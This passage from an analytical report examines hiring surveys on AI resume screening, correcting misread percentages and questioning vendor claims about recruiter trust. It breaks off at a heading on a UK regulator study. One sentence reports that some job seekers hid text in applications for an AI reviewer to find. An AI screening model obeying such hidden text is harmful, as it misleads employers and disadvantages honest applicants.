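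Writers who think software does most of the rejecting make similar errors. The Interview Guys' *The 300-Second Filter* reports that 82% of companies with AI recruitment tools use them to screen resumes, then cites "a separate survey" of 948 business leaders in which 83% of companies planned to do so. Resume Builder's poll of 948 leaders also found the 82% figure, so the article appears to count one poll twice.

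Jobgether's *AI Rejected Your Application. Here's Why No One Says So* says software decides who gets rejected "in a majority of cases". Its evidence is the same 83%, which was a forecast of how many companies would use AI to screen resumes by the end of 2025. Even if the forecast was accurate, some of those companies would have used AI only to rank applicants. The 83% is also probably not a share of all companies. If Resume Builder asked only the 68% of companies that expected to use AI in hiring, the share of all companies would be 56% (0.68 × 0.83).

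### Why rejected applicants can't settle the question

Six months after its recruiter interviews, Enhancv surveyed 1,066 US job seekers about the past year for *AI Hiring in 2026* (2026). Of these, 50.5% said they had received a rejection with "zero human feedback". Among those 538 people, 63.8% believed that AI was responsible, 13.9% thought a person was, and the rest said they had no way of knowing. About 32% of everyone surveyed (0.505 × 0.638) therefore blamed AI.

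The people who said they had no way of knowing were probably right, since applicants can rarely tell from a rejection email who made the decision. A rejection within seconds is good evidence that nobody read the application, and 11 of Enhancv's respondents described rejections that fast, but a knockout question can reject an applicant just as quickly without any AI.

Enhancv's 2026 article concludes that half of US job seekers are being rejected "by something they can't see", but its survey measured how many had received no feedback and what they suspected. The article acknowledges that applicants tend to assume the worst when they can't tell who or what rejected them, "whether the algorithm earned it or not". In 2025 Enhancv had concluded that people do most of the rejecting. The 2026 article cites Resume Builder's poll as evidence of how far AI has spread, and doesn't mention Enhancv's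 own interviews with recruiters. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since applicants may be wrong about who rejected them, but a reader who saw only the headlines would think that Enhancv had changed its mind.

Some of the smaller results are also unreliable. Enhancv reports that 84.7% of applicants are "operating in the dark" about AI. Most of these are the 68.5% who said the employer hadn't disclosed using AI, but some of those employers surely didn't use it. Enhancv also reports that 79.1% of the jobs people abandoned because of AI screening paid under $100,000. That figure is based on 658 answers, but only 335 respondents said they had abandoned a job application or interview for this reason. About half of the salary answers must therefore have come from people who hadn't reported abandoning anything.

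Asking whether something has *ever* happened also produces large numbers, because people apply for many jobs. Suppose that software rejects one application in ten. Someone who applies for 20 jobs then has the following chance of at least one automatic rejection:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

So 88% of such applicants could truthfully say that software had rejected them, although it rejected only 10% of their applications. The same effect could explain why 62% of Enhancv's respondents aged 25 to 34 reported a rejection without human feedback, compared with 32% of those aged 55 or over. Enhancv suggests that employers use more AI for early-career jobs, which may be true, but younger people may also apply for more jobs.

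Her Agenda's *AI is filtering out top candidates in hiring, recruiters admit* reports that 53% of 1,100 candidates in a British survey by the job site CV-Library believed AI had rejected them without a person ever reviewing their CV. This is useful evidence about trust in hiring but weak evidence of how often such rejections happen, particularly since the candidates had probably read some of the claims above.

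Applicants do know whether they spoke to anyone before an employer rejected them, and Greenhouse asked about this in its October 2026 survey, which included 2,832 active job seekers in five markets. In the US, 81% said an employer had turned them down in the past year without their speaking to anyone at the company, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). The figure was the same in the UK and Ireland, and slightly higher in Australia and Germany.

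People can answer that question reliably, but their answers show only that they were rejected before speaking to an interviewer. That also happens when a recruiter reads a resume and rejects it, which was normal long before AI. The headline of Michelle (2026), *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact*, makes the result sound more like rejection by a machine, although the article's summary correctly describes people who never spoke to an interviewer.

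Applicants' beliefs about screening software matter even when they are wrong, because applicants act on them. In the Greenhouse survey, 62% of US respondents had tried at least one tactic to get past the software. Of those, 40% had added skills or keywords they don't have (about a quarter of all US respondents, 0.62 × 0.40), and a third had hidden text in their applications for an AI reviewer to find. If a recruiter does read the resume, invented skills could easily lose the applicant the job.

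## SHRM's surveys and how many employers use AI in hiring at all

Converting a rate among employers that use AI in hiring into a share of all employers requires knowing how many use it, and the surveys disagree about that too. The share ranged from 51% to 79% in the resume companies' polls from 2024 to early 2026, but was 27% in a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the HR association.

### The December 2025 survey

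Of the HR professionals who answered, 39% said their HR function had adopted AI. Another 7% expected to launch it there in 2026, 23% said their organisation had AI only outside HR, and 31% had no plans for AI at all. Recruiting was the most common use within HR, at 27%.

SHRM doesn't say what the 27% is a percentage of, but describes it as half the share of organisations that neither have AI in HR nor plan to (54%). The 54% is a share of everyone surveyed (23% plus 31%), so the 27% presumably is too. If so, about seven in ten organisations with AI in HR use it for recruiting (27 out of 39).

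Using AI in recruiting can mean many things besides judging applicants. The survey in *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) covered 138 uses of AI across HR, and seven of the ten most common were in recruiting. The report mentions resume screening and candidate matching, but also writing job postings. It doesn't give the share of employers that let AI reject applicants without human review. Many respondents might not have known whether theirs did, since 56% said their organisation doesn't formally measure the success of its AI.

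Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

These respondents were better placed to answer than most people in the Pollfish polls because they all worked in HR. But they came from SHRM's own research panel, which is not a random sample of employers, and the data are unweighted, so the mix of small and large organisations depends on who answered. Since most employers are small, the share of all employers using AI in HR is probably closer to 33% than to 39%. If seven in ten of those employers used it in recruiting, the recruiting figure would be about 23%.

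The report also gives two sample sizes, 1,908 in the introduction and 1,722 in the methodology, without explaining the difference of 186 people. The difference hardly affects the precision, since the margin of error on the 39% would be about 2 points for a random sample of either size. The report's count of 399 respondents whose organisations don't use AI doesn't fit either sample size, because 31% of even the smaller one is more than 530 people. Perhaps many of them skipped the follow-up questions.

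SHRM has a commercial interest in the subject. Its report carries adverts between the findings for its seminars, its conferences and its credential in AI and "human intelligence", and suggests that organisations without AI may be missing a competitive advantage. But it's not obvious that this interest would inflate the adoption figure. SHRM could use a high figure to persuade HR staff that they are falling behind, but it could equally blame a low one on a lack of training. It also published a lower figure than it had ten months earlier, and warned readers not to rush. About a third of respondents at organisations that had deployed AI thought they were well behind other employers, a belief SHRM considers largely mistaken.

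### Did AI use in HR fall?

The table shows four SHRM surveys. The last column is a share of all organisations. For 2024 and 2025, it is the share that use AI in HR multiplied by the share of those that use it in recruiting.

| Survey | What counted | Used in HR | Used in recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Automation or AI | About 25% | Not published as a percentage |
| January 2024 | AI | 26% | 17% (0.26 × 0.64) |
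| February 2025 | AI | 43% | 22% (0.43 × 0.51) |
| December 2025 | AI adopted in the HR function | 39% | 27% |

The first two figures for HR measure different things, so the lack of growth between them doesn't mean that AI use stayed flat. The 2022 survey asked about "automation or AI", though "intelligent automation" would be the more accurate term, according to SHRM's own news story on the results. The 2024 survey asked only about AI.

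Another 2024 question shows how much that mattered. In SHRM's *2024 Talent Trends* (2024), 62% of the organisations using AI in HR had started within the past year and 26% one to two years earlier. At most 12% had started before that:

0.26 × 0.12 = 0.03

Only about 3% of organisations in the 2024 survey recalled using AI in HR by early 2022, although about 25% had reported using automation or AI at that time. Most of the tools counted in 2022 were probably ordinary automation, though some organisations may have stopped using AI between the surveys, and the two samples differed.

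The drop from 43% to 39% is harder to explain. If the samples were random, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 4-point drop. A change in the mix of employers could produce one, but going by the December adoption rates, about 15% of the sample would have to shift from the largest employers to the smallest.

A change of question seems more likely. In February 2025, SHRM reported on organisations that use AI to support HR activities. In December, it reported on those that had adopted AI in their HR function, and separately counted those that had launched it elsewhere. An HR manager who drafts job ads in ChatGPT when the employer hasn't launched any AI fits the first description better than the second. Such use was common. SHRM found that in 2024, 28% of organisations with AI in HR got their tools from somewhere other than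 a vendor or their own developers, most commonly from publicly available AI such as ChatGPT.

Recruiting use seems to have risen from 17% to 22% to 27%, even though the overall HR figure fell. The middle figure is uncertain because the text of the 2025 report gives the share using AI in recruiting as 51%, while a graphic on the same page shows 40% without explanation. If the 40% has the same base as the 51%, the 2025 figure would be 17%, the same as the year before, and there would still be an increase to 27% by December 2025.

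Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite the rise from 26% to 43% as evidence that employers increasingly delegate hiring to AI. The two surveys used the same panel and similar wording, so comparing them is a reasonable way to measure the growth of AI use in HR. But the most common recruiting use in both years was writing job descriptions, which doesn't involve decisions about applicants. The figures can't support the paper's opening statement that automated systems often reject applications before a person reads them.

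### Filtering out the unqualified

SHRM came closest to asking about automatic rejection in 2022. In that survey, 64% of HR professionals whose organisations used automation or AI said the tools "automatically filter out unqualified applicants", according to SHRM's press release. As a share of all organisations:

0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16

The 16% could be too high if SHRM asked only organisations that used the tools in recruiting, a smaller group than those using them anywhere in HR. The survey had a better sample than the later ones because SHRM invited a random selection of its active members, of whom 1,688 took part. But members aren't representative of all employers, and the press release doesn't include the number of people who declined.

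Filtering out an applicant could mean rejecting them, or moving them to a list that a recruiter might still open. It also includes knockout questions, because the survey counted plain automation. Even so, the 64% is not much lower than the 71% and 74% of AI users who said in the resume companies' polls that AI rejects applicants. This fits the suspicion that many managers in those polls were thinking of knockout rules.

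By 2024, SHRM's published results no longer included the filtering answer. They listed six reasons why organisations use AI in recruiting, such as saving time and reducing costs, but none was about removing unqualified applicants. The closest item was in a separate list of uses, where 10% of organisations with AI in recruiting said they used it to pre-select applicants for interviews, or about 2% of all organisations (0.26 × 0.64 × 0.10). Even these employers may have had a person check the applicants the AI did not select.

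The same survey provides some indirect evidence of wider automation. Of the HR professionals using AI in recruiting, 49% (about 8% of all organisations) said it had improved the quantity of applications they must review manually. Software could achieve that by rejecting applicants or by ranking them so well that recruiters can stop reviewing earlier. In 2022, when the survey counted automation as well as AI, 68% reported the improvement.

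SHRM's more recent reports on recruiting don't fill the gap. In its 2026 survey of recruiting executives, 85% expected chatbots and automated resume screening tools to become more common, but that figure is a forecast and combines the two technologies. SHRM cited Resume Builder's figure of 71% for AI rejecting applicants without human oversight.

### The 44% that became a share of all employers

In SHRM's 2025 Talent Trends survey of 2,040 HR professionals, 43% of organisations used AI in HR. Of those, 51% used it in recruiting, and 44% of that smaller group used it to screen resumes. Articles about hiring often report the 44% as a share of all organisations.

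The report's wording makes this easy to miss. It says that "just over half of organizations (51%)" use AI to support recruiting, which sounds like a share of everyone. It can't be, since only 43% use AI anywhere in HR. The share of all organisations that screened resumes with AI was:

0.43 × 0.51 × 0.44 = 0.10

So about 10% of organisations screened resumes with AI in early 2025, less than a quarter of what the popular version suggests. The equivalent figure for January 2024 is 6% (0.26 × 0.64 × 0.34), so the practice was growing quickly from a low level.

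*AI Resume Screening Statistics 2026* (2026), a page from Stealth Agents, which sells virtual assistant services, is inconsistent about which group the 44% is a share of. It correctly gives the figure as a share of organisations that use AI for recruiting, but its headline figures refer to "AI-using organizations", a much larger group. A table further down describes the 44% simply as organisations using AI for resume screening.

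The page then compares the 44% with a LinkedIn figure of 37% for organisations using or experimenting with generative AI in recruiting. Stealth Agents attributes the difference to survey populations and definitions, but doesn't mention that the two percentages have different bases. The closest SHRM equivalent to LinkedIn's 37% is the 22% of organisations that used AI in recruiting. LinkedIn's figure is much higher, perhaps because it includes experiments.

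### Figures from outside SHRM

About 17% of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau, whose survey has the best sample of those on the subject and now asks a broader question than it used to. In December 2025, 62% of SHRM's respondents said their organisation used AI somewhere.

Both numbers could be roughly right for their own groups. Most American businesses are very small and have nobody whose job is HR, so they could hardly appear in a survey of HR professionals. But SHRM's 27% can't then describe all businesses, because more employers would be recruiting with AI than use AI for anything. If AI users in the Census survey were as likely to use it in recruiting as those in SHRM's, the share of all businesses would be:

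0.17 × 27/62 = 0.07

For someone looking for a job, SHRM's figure is probably more relevant than the 7%, since many tiny businesses rarely advertise a vacancy.

The resume companies' figures for AI use are harder to reconcile with SHRM's. O'Bannon reports that 73% of MyPerfectResume's respondents used AI in hiring decisions, almost three times SHRM's 27% for AI use anywhere in recruiting. The MyPerfectResume figure should be the lower of the two, because it leaves out employers that only use AI to write job ads. Three months of growth can't plausibly explain the gap. Pollfish may have reached more people at large companies, but even among SHRM's largest employers, only 60% used AI anywhere in HR.

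Online samples may also attract people who use AI a lot. For a hiring experiment, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US, through the survey platform Prolific. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the work. Participants chose between pairs of invented resumes, and some mentioned AI when explaining their choices. Of those, 55.4% of infrequent AI users and 19.4% of frequent users were negative about applicants' AI skills, as were 30.7% overall. That combination is only possible if about 31% were infrequent users:

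0.31 × 55.4% + 0.69 × 19.4% = 31%

The other 69% used AI more than monthly. Among HR professionals in SHRM's survey whose organisations had implemented AI, 55% used it at least weekly. The comparison is rough, because people who bring up AI unprompted are probably unusually interested in it. A recruiter's own use also isn't the same as an employer's practice, since someone can use ChatGPT every day at a company whose hiring software has no AI.

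A 2021 survey of executives in the US, the UK and Germany, cited by Wang and colleagues, gives a far higher figure for screening software in general. Over 90% of the executives whose companies had recruitment management software said it filtered or ranked applicants. That figure excludes employers without the software, and filtering or ranking covers everything from a knockout question to a sorted list that a recruiter reads to the end. The survey shows that software commonly helps with screening, but not that it rejects anyone by itself.

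### Combining adoption with rejection

No SHRM survey measures both AI adoption and AI rejection without review, but the share of all employers that let AI reject applicants without review can be estimated by multiplying SHRM's 27% adoption rate by the rejection rates among AI users in other polls. The highest rate in the table is from Resume.org, which TechIntelPro also reported. The lowest is from the Resume Genius poll, in which 79% used AI and 6% let it advance or reject applicants with limited review.

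| What AI users reported | Rate among AI users | Share of all employers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reject without human review (Resume.org) | 74% | 20% |
| AI screens people out by human-set rules, or acts with limited review (Resume Genius) | 32% (25 out of 79) | 9% |
| AI can advance or reject with limited review (Resume Genius) | 8% (6 out of 79) | 2% |

The range is wide, but even the top of it is far below "three in four companies". It also assumes that an AI user in one survey resembles an AI user in another, and for the 20% that assumption is doubtful. In Resume.org's poll, 79% of companies using AI in hiring had it review resumes. In SHRM's February 2025 survey, only 44% of organisations with AI in recruiting used it to screen them. If that share still held in December:

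0.27 × 0.44 = 0.12

Only about 12% of employers would then use AI to screen resumes, so 20% couldn't be letting it reject people based on their resumes. Even if nearly all of the 12% allowed it, as Resume.org's figures imply, that would be about 11% of employers.

The Resume Genius poll matches SHRM's data better. In that poll, 79% of managers used AI and 35% used it to screen or rank resumes. That is 44% of the AI users, the same proportion as in SHRM's survey. This match is a reason to prefer the lower estimates, but not a conclusive one, because AI resume screening probably grew during 2025 and the tick-all-that-apply format may have lowered both SHRM's 44% and Resume Genius' 35%.

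A plausible range for late 2025 is therefore about 2% to 11% of employers with HR staff, with 20% as an outer limit. For all American businesses, the 7% estimate based on Census data would give about 0.6% to 5%. These figures exclude knockout rules that use no AI, which could make automatic rejection by any kind of software much more common.

The estimates are also a year old. If every organisation that planned to launch AI in HR during 2026 did so, 46% of organisations would have it by now. If the same proportion of those used it in recruiting as before, that would be about 32% of all organisations. The upper limit would then rise from 20% to 24%, and the lowest estimate would stay at about 2%.

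### Why more applicants than employers may be affected

Large employers use AI more often and receive more applications, so the share of applications that go to employers with AI is higher than the share of employers that have it. SHRM doesn't publish recruiting use by size, but if the proportion of AI users that recruit with it is the same everywhere, about 23% of small employers (0.33 × 27/39) and 42% of the largest (0.60 × 27/39) do so. The table applies these rates to an imaginary job market:

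| | Employers | Applications to each | Employers with AI in recruiting | Applications to those employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9,800 | 200 | 2,254 (23%) | 450,800 |
| Largest | 200 | 50,000 | 84 (42%) | 4,200,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,338 (23%) | 4,650,800 (39%) |

Here 23% of employers use AI in recruiting, but they receive 39% of the applications. Even if the largest employers received nearly every application, that share could not exceed 42%, the rate of AI use among those employers. Multiplying 42% by the highest and lowest rejection rates gives 31% and 3%. Employer size alone therefore can't mean that most applicants face a practice that is rare among employers.

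The share could be higher if large employers that use AI are more willing than smaller ones to let it reject people. They have more applications to process, which is a good reason to automate, but they also have more lawyers and attract more attention when something goes wrong.

The number of applicants per vacancy also matters. In SHRM's 2026 Talent Trends survey, 68% of HR professionals had difficulty recruiting full-time staff, and too few applicants was among the main reasons. An employer with six applicants doesn't need software to reject any of them. Other employers may still be overwhelmed, and most applicants may still be in large pools. Suppose an employer has nine vacancies with 20 applicants each and one with 1,000, and turns on automatic rejection only for the last. The feature then applies to 10% of its vacancies but 85% of its applicants (1,000 out of 1,180).

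Not every applicant who faces automatic rejection is rejected. If the software rejects 400 of the 1,000 and a recruiter reads the rest, AI has rejected 34% of the employer's applicants. If it rejects 900, it has rejected 76%.

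## What recruiters and executives say about trusting AI screening and rankings

Several surveys of executives, recruiters and hiring managers have found that many who rely on screening software have doubts about its results. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell hiring software, and the questions tend to be vaguer than the headlines.

### The Harvard survey of executives

*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) is a study of people who want to work but whom employers overlook. Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture ran the project, which included an online survey of 2,275 senior leaders in January and February 2020, about 760 each in the US, the UK and Germany. The leaders ranged from heads of HR to chief executives, all at companies with at least 50 employees. Accenture contributed its expertise for free, and Fuller discloses that it pays him as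 a member of one of its programmes.

This is the survey that Wang and colleagues cited for the finding that over 90% of executives with recruitment management software use it to filter or rank applicants. Such software works alongside an applicant tracking system and can advertise jobs, score candidates and schedule interviews. The exact figures were 94% for low- and middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills jobs. In their summary, Fuller and colleagues give this as "more than 90% of employers in our survey", which is impossible, because only 63% had the software. Among all the employers, the shares are:

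low- and middle-skills jobs: 0.63 × 0.94 = 0.59

high-skills jobs: 0.63 × 0.92 = 0.58

These aren't figures for rejection either, because employers whose software only sorts applicants count too.

Another question separated filtering from ranking. Executives went through 12 criteria, such as years of experience and criminal record, and indicated whether their software used each one to rank candidates or to "filter out" candidates. For middle-skills jobs, 48% said it filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months, the rule that HiringThing cited as applying to 49% of companies. Fuller and colleagues describe this as almost half of the companies surveyed, but only those whose software filtered or ranked applicants saw the question:

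0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48 = 0.28

So between 28% and 59% of the employers had software that filtered people out of middle-skills jobs. The exact share is unclear because some may have filtered only on other criteria. Being filtered out may not mean rejection, because a recruiter can often remove a filter and see the whole list again. Fuller and colleagues write that a recruiter will never see an application with such a gap, but the survey question didn't cover what happened to applicants after they were filtered out.

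The survey's other well-known result is that 88% of executives said their hiring process screens out qualified people for high-skills jobs. For low- and middle-skills jobs the figure was 94%. Both figures combine the answers "always", "often" and "sometimes". The question was whether the organisation's "hiring system filters out" people who would do the job well but lack something listed in the job description. Only employers with recruitment management software answered it.

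"Sometimes" is true of almost any way of hiring, even one in which a person carefully reads every resume. Just over a quarter of the executives chose it for high-skills jobs, so about six in ten chose "always" or "often", which is a more meaningful number. "Hiring system" is also ambiguous, because some executives may have taken it to mean the software and others the whole process, including the people who wrote the job description.

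A less famous result is better evidence that the criteria were too strict. Forty-seven percent of the executives said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skills hires met every requirement in the job posting. These employers may have settled for less because workers were scarce, but many of the requirements can't have been essential. The software at these companies also wasn't rejecting everyone who failed to match the job description, or the hires who fell short could hardly have got through it.

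Fuller and colleagues also report that 78% of executives estimated that filtering eliminated half or more of the candidates for middle-skills jobs. In MyPerfectResume's 2026 poll, only 14% of respondents, or 19% of those whose employers used AI in hiring decisions, said that AI rejected more than half of applicants. Fuller and colleagues' figure is probably higher partly because filtering includes ordinary rules, such as requiring a licence. Both surveys rely on estimates by people who may never have looked at the records.

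The Harvard Gazette (2021), the university's own news site, reported that overlooked workers' applications "usually go straight to the rejection pile". A survey about filtering or ranking couldn't establish that, though it may have been true of many of them. The fieldwork is also almost seven years old and predates ChatGPT, so it's better evidence of what employers thought about rigid rules than of what they think about AI models that read resumes.

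### Greenhouse's recruiters and hiring managers

Greenhouse, the hiring-software vendor, surveyed people who work more closely with the software. Its November press release, *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), covers 665 recruiters and hiring managers in the US. Greenhouse's download page for *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) lists them as 219 recruiters and 446 hiring managers. The press release gives no details of how Greenhouse found them.

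The two groups answered different questions, which is easy to miss in the coverage:

| Answer | Who gave it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI or an applicant tracking system does most of the screening | Recruiters | 53% |
| AI has improved hiring overall | Recruiters | 50% |
| Very confident that the systems aren't rejecting qualified candidates | Recruiters | 21% |
| Not confident in the AI systems | Recruiters | 25% |
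| No idea what the algorithms prioritise | Recruiters | 8% |
| AI helps to make faster and better decisions with fewer recruiter resources | Hiring managers | 70% |

The 53% figure comes from *Greenhouse*, an article in the HR trade publication UNLEASH. HR Dive describes the same result as more than half of respondents having handed over most screening to AI "or applicant tracking systems". Under that wording, a recruiter whose system rejects applicants through knockout questions could truthfully say yes without using any AI.

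Employers' answers about screening seem to depend heavily on how specific the question is. Survale, which runs an annual benchmark of how employers treat candidates, writes that for two years most participants said they didn't use AI to screen. When it asked about specific kinds of technology, including tools for "screening, matching, and/or ranking", 39% of the North American participants said they used them. Many employers apparently don't think of ranking as screening unless the question mentions it.

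Sources also disagree about the 25%. Greenhouse describes these recruiters as not confident in their AI systems "at all", but UNLEASH reports that the figure combines "not very confident" with "not confident at all". If UNLEASH is right, Greenhouse's press release exaggerates their lack of confidence. UNLEASH gives the 25% as a share "of these managers", right after the sentence about the 53%, so it might cover only recruiters who leave screening to software. In that case it would be about 13% of all recruiters surveyed (0.53 × 0.25). UNLEASH's headline is certainly wrong, because it gives 25% as the share of hiring managers who use AI to screen applicants.

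With only 219 recruiters, the results are also imprecise. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 21% would be:

1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 219) = 0.054

The margin of error is about 5 points either way, which gives a range of 16% to 26%. If Greenhouse asked only the 53% who leave most screening to software, about 116 people, the margin would be about 7 points. The 8% who had no idea what the algorithms prioritise are only 17 or 18 recruiters.

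Even so, the survey is fairly good evidence that recruiters rely on screening they aren't sure about. If all 219 answered both questions, at most 21% were very confident, so at least 32% (53 minus 21) left most screening to software without being very confident in it. If Greenhouse asked only the 53% about their confidence, the share would be 42% (0.53 × 0.79). But the survey doesn't show how many rely on software they distrust. Unless Greenhouse asked only the 53%, the 25% who weren't confident could all be recruiters who do most of the screening themselves.

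### Are people further from the software happier with it?

The contrast between 70% of hiring managers and 21% of recruiters suggests that the people who work least directly with the software like it most. One plausible reason is that hiring managers usually see a shortlist, so they can judge the applicants on it but have little chance to notice a good one who was left out. Recruiters see more of the pool and get blamed when the software misses someone.

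But the two percentages measure different things, because hiring managers answered a question about benefits and recruiters answered one about mistakes. The closest match for the managers' 70% is the 50% of recruiters who thought AI had improved hiring. If the samples were random, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 8 points, so chance wouldn't explain it, but the wording might. The managers' statement combines speed, quality and savings on recruiters, and someone who agreed only about speed may well have agreed to the whole statement. Recruiters had less reason to welcome a reduced need for recruiters.

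The Harvard executives don't fit the pattern either. Most worked even less directly with the software than a hiring manager does, yet 88% said their hiring system filtered out good people. Large majorities seem to say yes when asked whether screening loses qualified applicants, and also when asked whether AI is useful. Both opinions are reasonable, and many people probably hold both.

Hiring managers' enthusiasm for AI also has limits. In the same survey, 68% said they were more involved in hiring than a year earlier, and 39% were doing more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. Greenhouse claimed in its headline that 70% of hiring managers "trust AI to make" faster and better decisions, but the managers had made the much weaker statement that AI helps *them* make decisions.

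### Three years of HireVue surveys

HireVue, which sells video interviews, assessments and an AI interviewer, has asked about trust in AI every year since 2024. According to its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily but only 41% trust it. HireVue says the gap between use and trust is widening.

However, the 77% includes anyone who uses AI at work for any purpose. In HireVue's 2025 survey, the tool HR professionals mentioned most often was ChatGPT, which someone might use only to write emails. The share using AI to screen resumes in 2026 was 43%, almost the same as the share who trusted AI. These could be the same people, or the two groups could barely overlap. HireVue hasn't published how much those who screen with AI trust it, so its survey is weaker evidence than Greenhouse's that people rely on tools they doubt.

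It's also unclear what counts as trust. In the 2026 report, 41% "trust AI systems overall", but on HireVue's download page for the report, 41% "fully trust AI". Someone who trusts the software somewhat could belong to the first group but not the second.

In HireVue's *The 2024 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2024), the share of HR professionals who trust AI's candidate recommendations depends on which answers count as trust. Of the 1,000 surveyed, 39% trusted the recommendations very much or completely, and another 52% trusted them "somewhat or a little". HireVue could therefore have reported 39% or 91%. It listed 73% in its key findings, presumably by counting "somewhat" and leaving out "a little".

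The table shows the answers for all three years. The 2025 figures come from HireVue's *2025 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2025). The trust figures for the first two years count, or appear to count, only people with a high level of trust. The 2026 figures probably do too, given the words "fully trust".

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to screen resumes | 27% | 35% | 43% |
| Trust AI systems | 37% | 51% | 41% |
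| Trust AI's recommendations | 39% | 53% | 40% |

HireVue wrote in 2025 that trust was "surging". Its 2026 report described trust as "stabilizing" in one place and growing in another, although HireVue's own figures had fallen by 10 and 13 points. With random samples of 1,000 HR professionals a year, the margin of error on the 13-point drop would be about 4 points.

The fall may still not reflect a real change of opinion. The 2024 and 2025 results are for HR professionals, while HireVue describes the 2026 sample as more than 3,100 "global hiring managers". Even that description is doubtful, because the report also says how many candidates use AI to write resumes and how many would rather deal with a person, and hiring managers couldn't have answered those questions for them. Either the 3,100 includes job seekers or those results come from another survey. HireVue has also changed its figures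 for earlier years. In 2025 it reported that weekly use of AI had risen from 58% to 72%, but a year later it gave figures of 54% and 70% for the same two years.

### Trusting AI to match but not to decide

HR staff's trust in AI depends on the task. In Avature's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), a survey by another vendor, only 8% trusted AI to make hiring decisions without human oversight, but 64% were comfortable with AI matching candidates to roles. Avature classes matching, along with answering candidates' questions, as repetitive, low-risk work.

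Matching isn't low-risk for applicants if it means nobody reads their applications. An HR manager could belong to both the 64% and the 92% who don't trust AI to decide by itself, and still work at a company where most applicants never get a person's attention.

Job seekers seem to set a similar limit on AI's role. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. Respondents were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system if AI made suggestions and a person decided than if AI decided alone. The advantage was 26 points if AI screened applicants first and a person then decided among those who passed. Under that arrangement, AI may have decided alone about everyone who didn't pass, but respondents may not have noticed this because they saw only the short description "AI screens applicants first, human decides".

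Avature also reports that 98% don't completely trust generative AI to make workforce decisions, including 26% who don't trust it at all. The 26% is a better measure of serious distrust, because few people completely trust their colleagues to make such decisions either.

Vendors can use any of these results to promote their products. In its press release, Greenhouse recommends identity verification and clearer signals about candidates, and its page *11 best recruitment automation software (2026)* promotes the company's own fraud detection and "AI governance" features. After reporting low trust, HireVue claims that its own AI is transparent and scientifically valid. In 2025, when its figures showed high trust, it used them to argue that employers should adopt AI as a partner. A finding that AI is widely used but widely doubted is especially convenient for a vendor, which may be why HireVue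 compared trust with the 77% rather than the 43%.

### Whether low confidence is evidence of mistakes

It's tempting to read the 21% in Greenhouse's survey as an admission that the software makes a lot of mistakes. But the recruiters were saying how sure they were that it *doesn't* reject qualified people, which is a very high standard. Suppose that software rejects 460 of 500 applicants and is right about 98% of them:

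460 × 2% = 9

Nine qualified people have lost their chance of the job. A recruiter who knew this would have to say that she wasn't confident, even though the software was nearly always right. That makes it surprising that as many as 21% were very confident. Some may have had good reasons, such as software that rejects only people without a legally required licence, while others may never have checked.

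Most recruiters have little evidence for judging whether to trust AI screening. They find out when the software recommends someone unsuitable, because they read the resume or meet the person. When it rejects someone suitable, usually nobody learns how well that person would have done the job. Recruiters' confidence in the software can therefore have little to do with its quality, and a thoughtful recruiter may doubt even good software.

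Greenhouse also did not publish a comparison with human screening. A recruiter who spends 31 seconds on each resume will reject some qualified people too, especially towards the end of a pile of 500. If only 21% were also very confident in their own judgement, the result would be evidence that screening is hard, and only weak evidence about AI.

An employer could measure the mistakes directly by taking 100 of the 460 rejected applications at random, mixing them with some that the software had passed, and giving them to experienced recruiters who don't know which are which. If the recruiters thought 5 of the 100 rejected applicants deserved an interview, the software had probably turned away about 23 such people in all (5% of 460), though with a sample this small the true number could easily be half or double that. The recruiters could be wrong too, so a few employers might also interview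 the five. None of the vendors' surveys reports whether respondents had done anything like this.

### Whether trust affects who gets read

A recruiter who distrusts a ranking won't necessarily read more applications than one who trusts it. Suppose two recruiters each have 500 ranked applicants and time to read 40. One believes the ranking is excellent, and the other thinks it's mediocre but better than alphabetical order. Both start at the top and stop at number 40, so the same 460 applicants go unread.

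Greenhouse's *The AI trust tipping point* (2026) says that recruiters use AI as a first filter because they get more applications than they can review, but that they don't have enough confidence in the tools to let them run "fully unsupervised". The recruiters who told Greenhouse that AI had improved hiring mostly credited it with saving time on screening and scheduling. Recruiters can value that without thinking the software is particularly good at judging people.

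HireVue's figures also suggest that employers' use of AI doesn't depend much on their trust in it. The share screening resumes with AI rose by 8 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, when trust went up, and by another 8 the following year, when trust went down. If trust were the main thing holding employers back, growth should have slowed in the second year. But the samples differed each year, so the figures can't show what any one employer did.

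Distrust can still help applicants if it changes what recruiters do. A recruiter who doubts the scores might turn off a rejection threshold, or choose ten of the 40 applications she reads at random from the bottom of the list. Someone ranked 300th would then have a small chance of being read instead of none. Most recruiters in Enhancv's study who had match scores called them only a guide, but a recruiter can say that sincerely and still never open the 300th application. To find out whether doubts make a difference, researchers would have to ask the same recruiters how much they trust the ranking and how far down it they read for their last vacancy. Greenhouse, HireVue and Avature have published figures only on trust.

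## What the UK regulator and academic interviewers found when they examined human review

The polls did not define "human review" or "human oversight" for respondents. Two studies published in 2026 examined what it involves. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, questioned 37 employers, and researchers at New York University interviewed 22 American recruiters. In both studies, some participants said that humans made the decisions but described a process in which nobody seriously considered some applicants.

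### How the regulator chose and questioned employers

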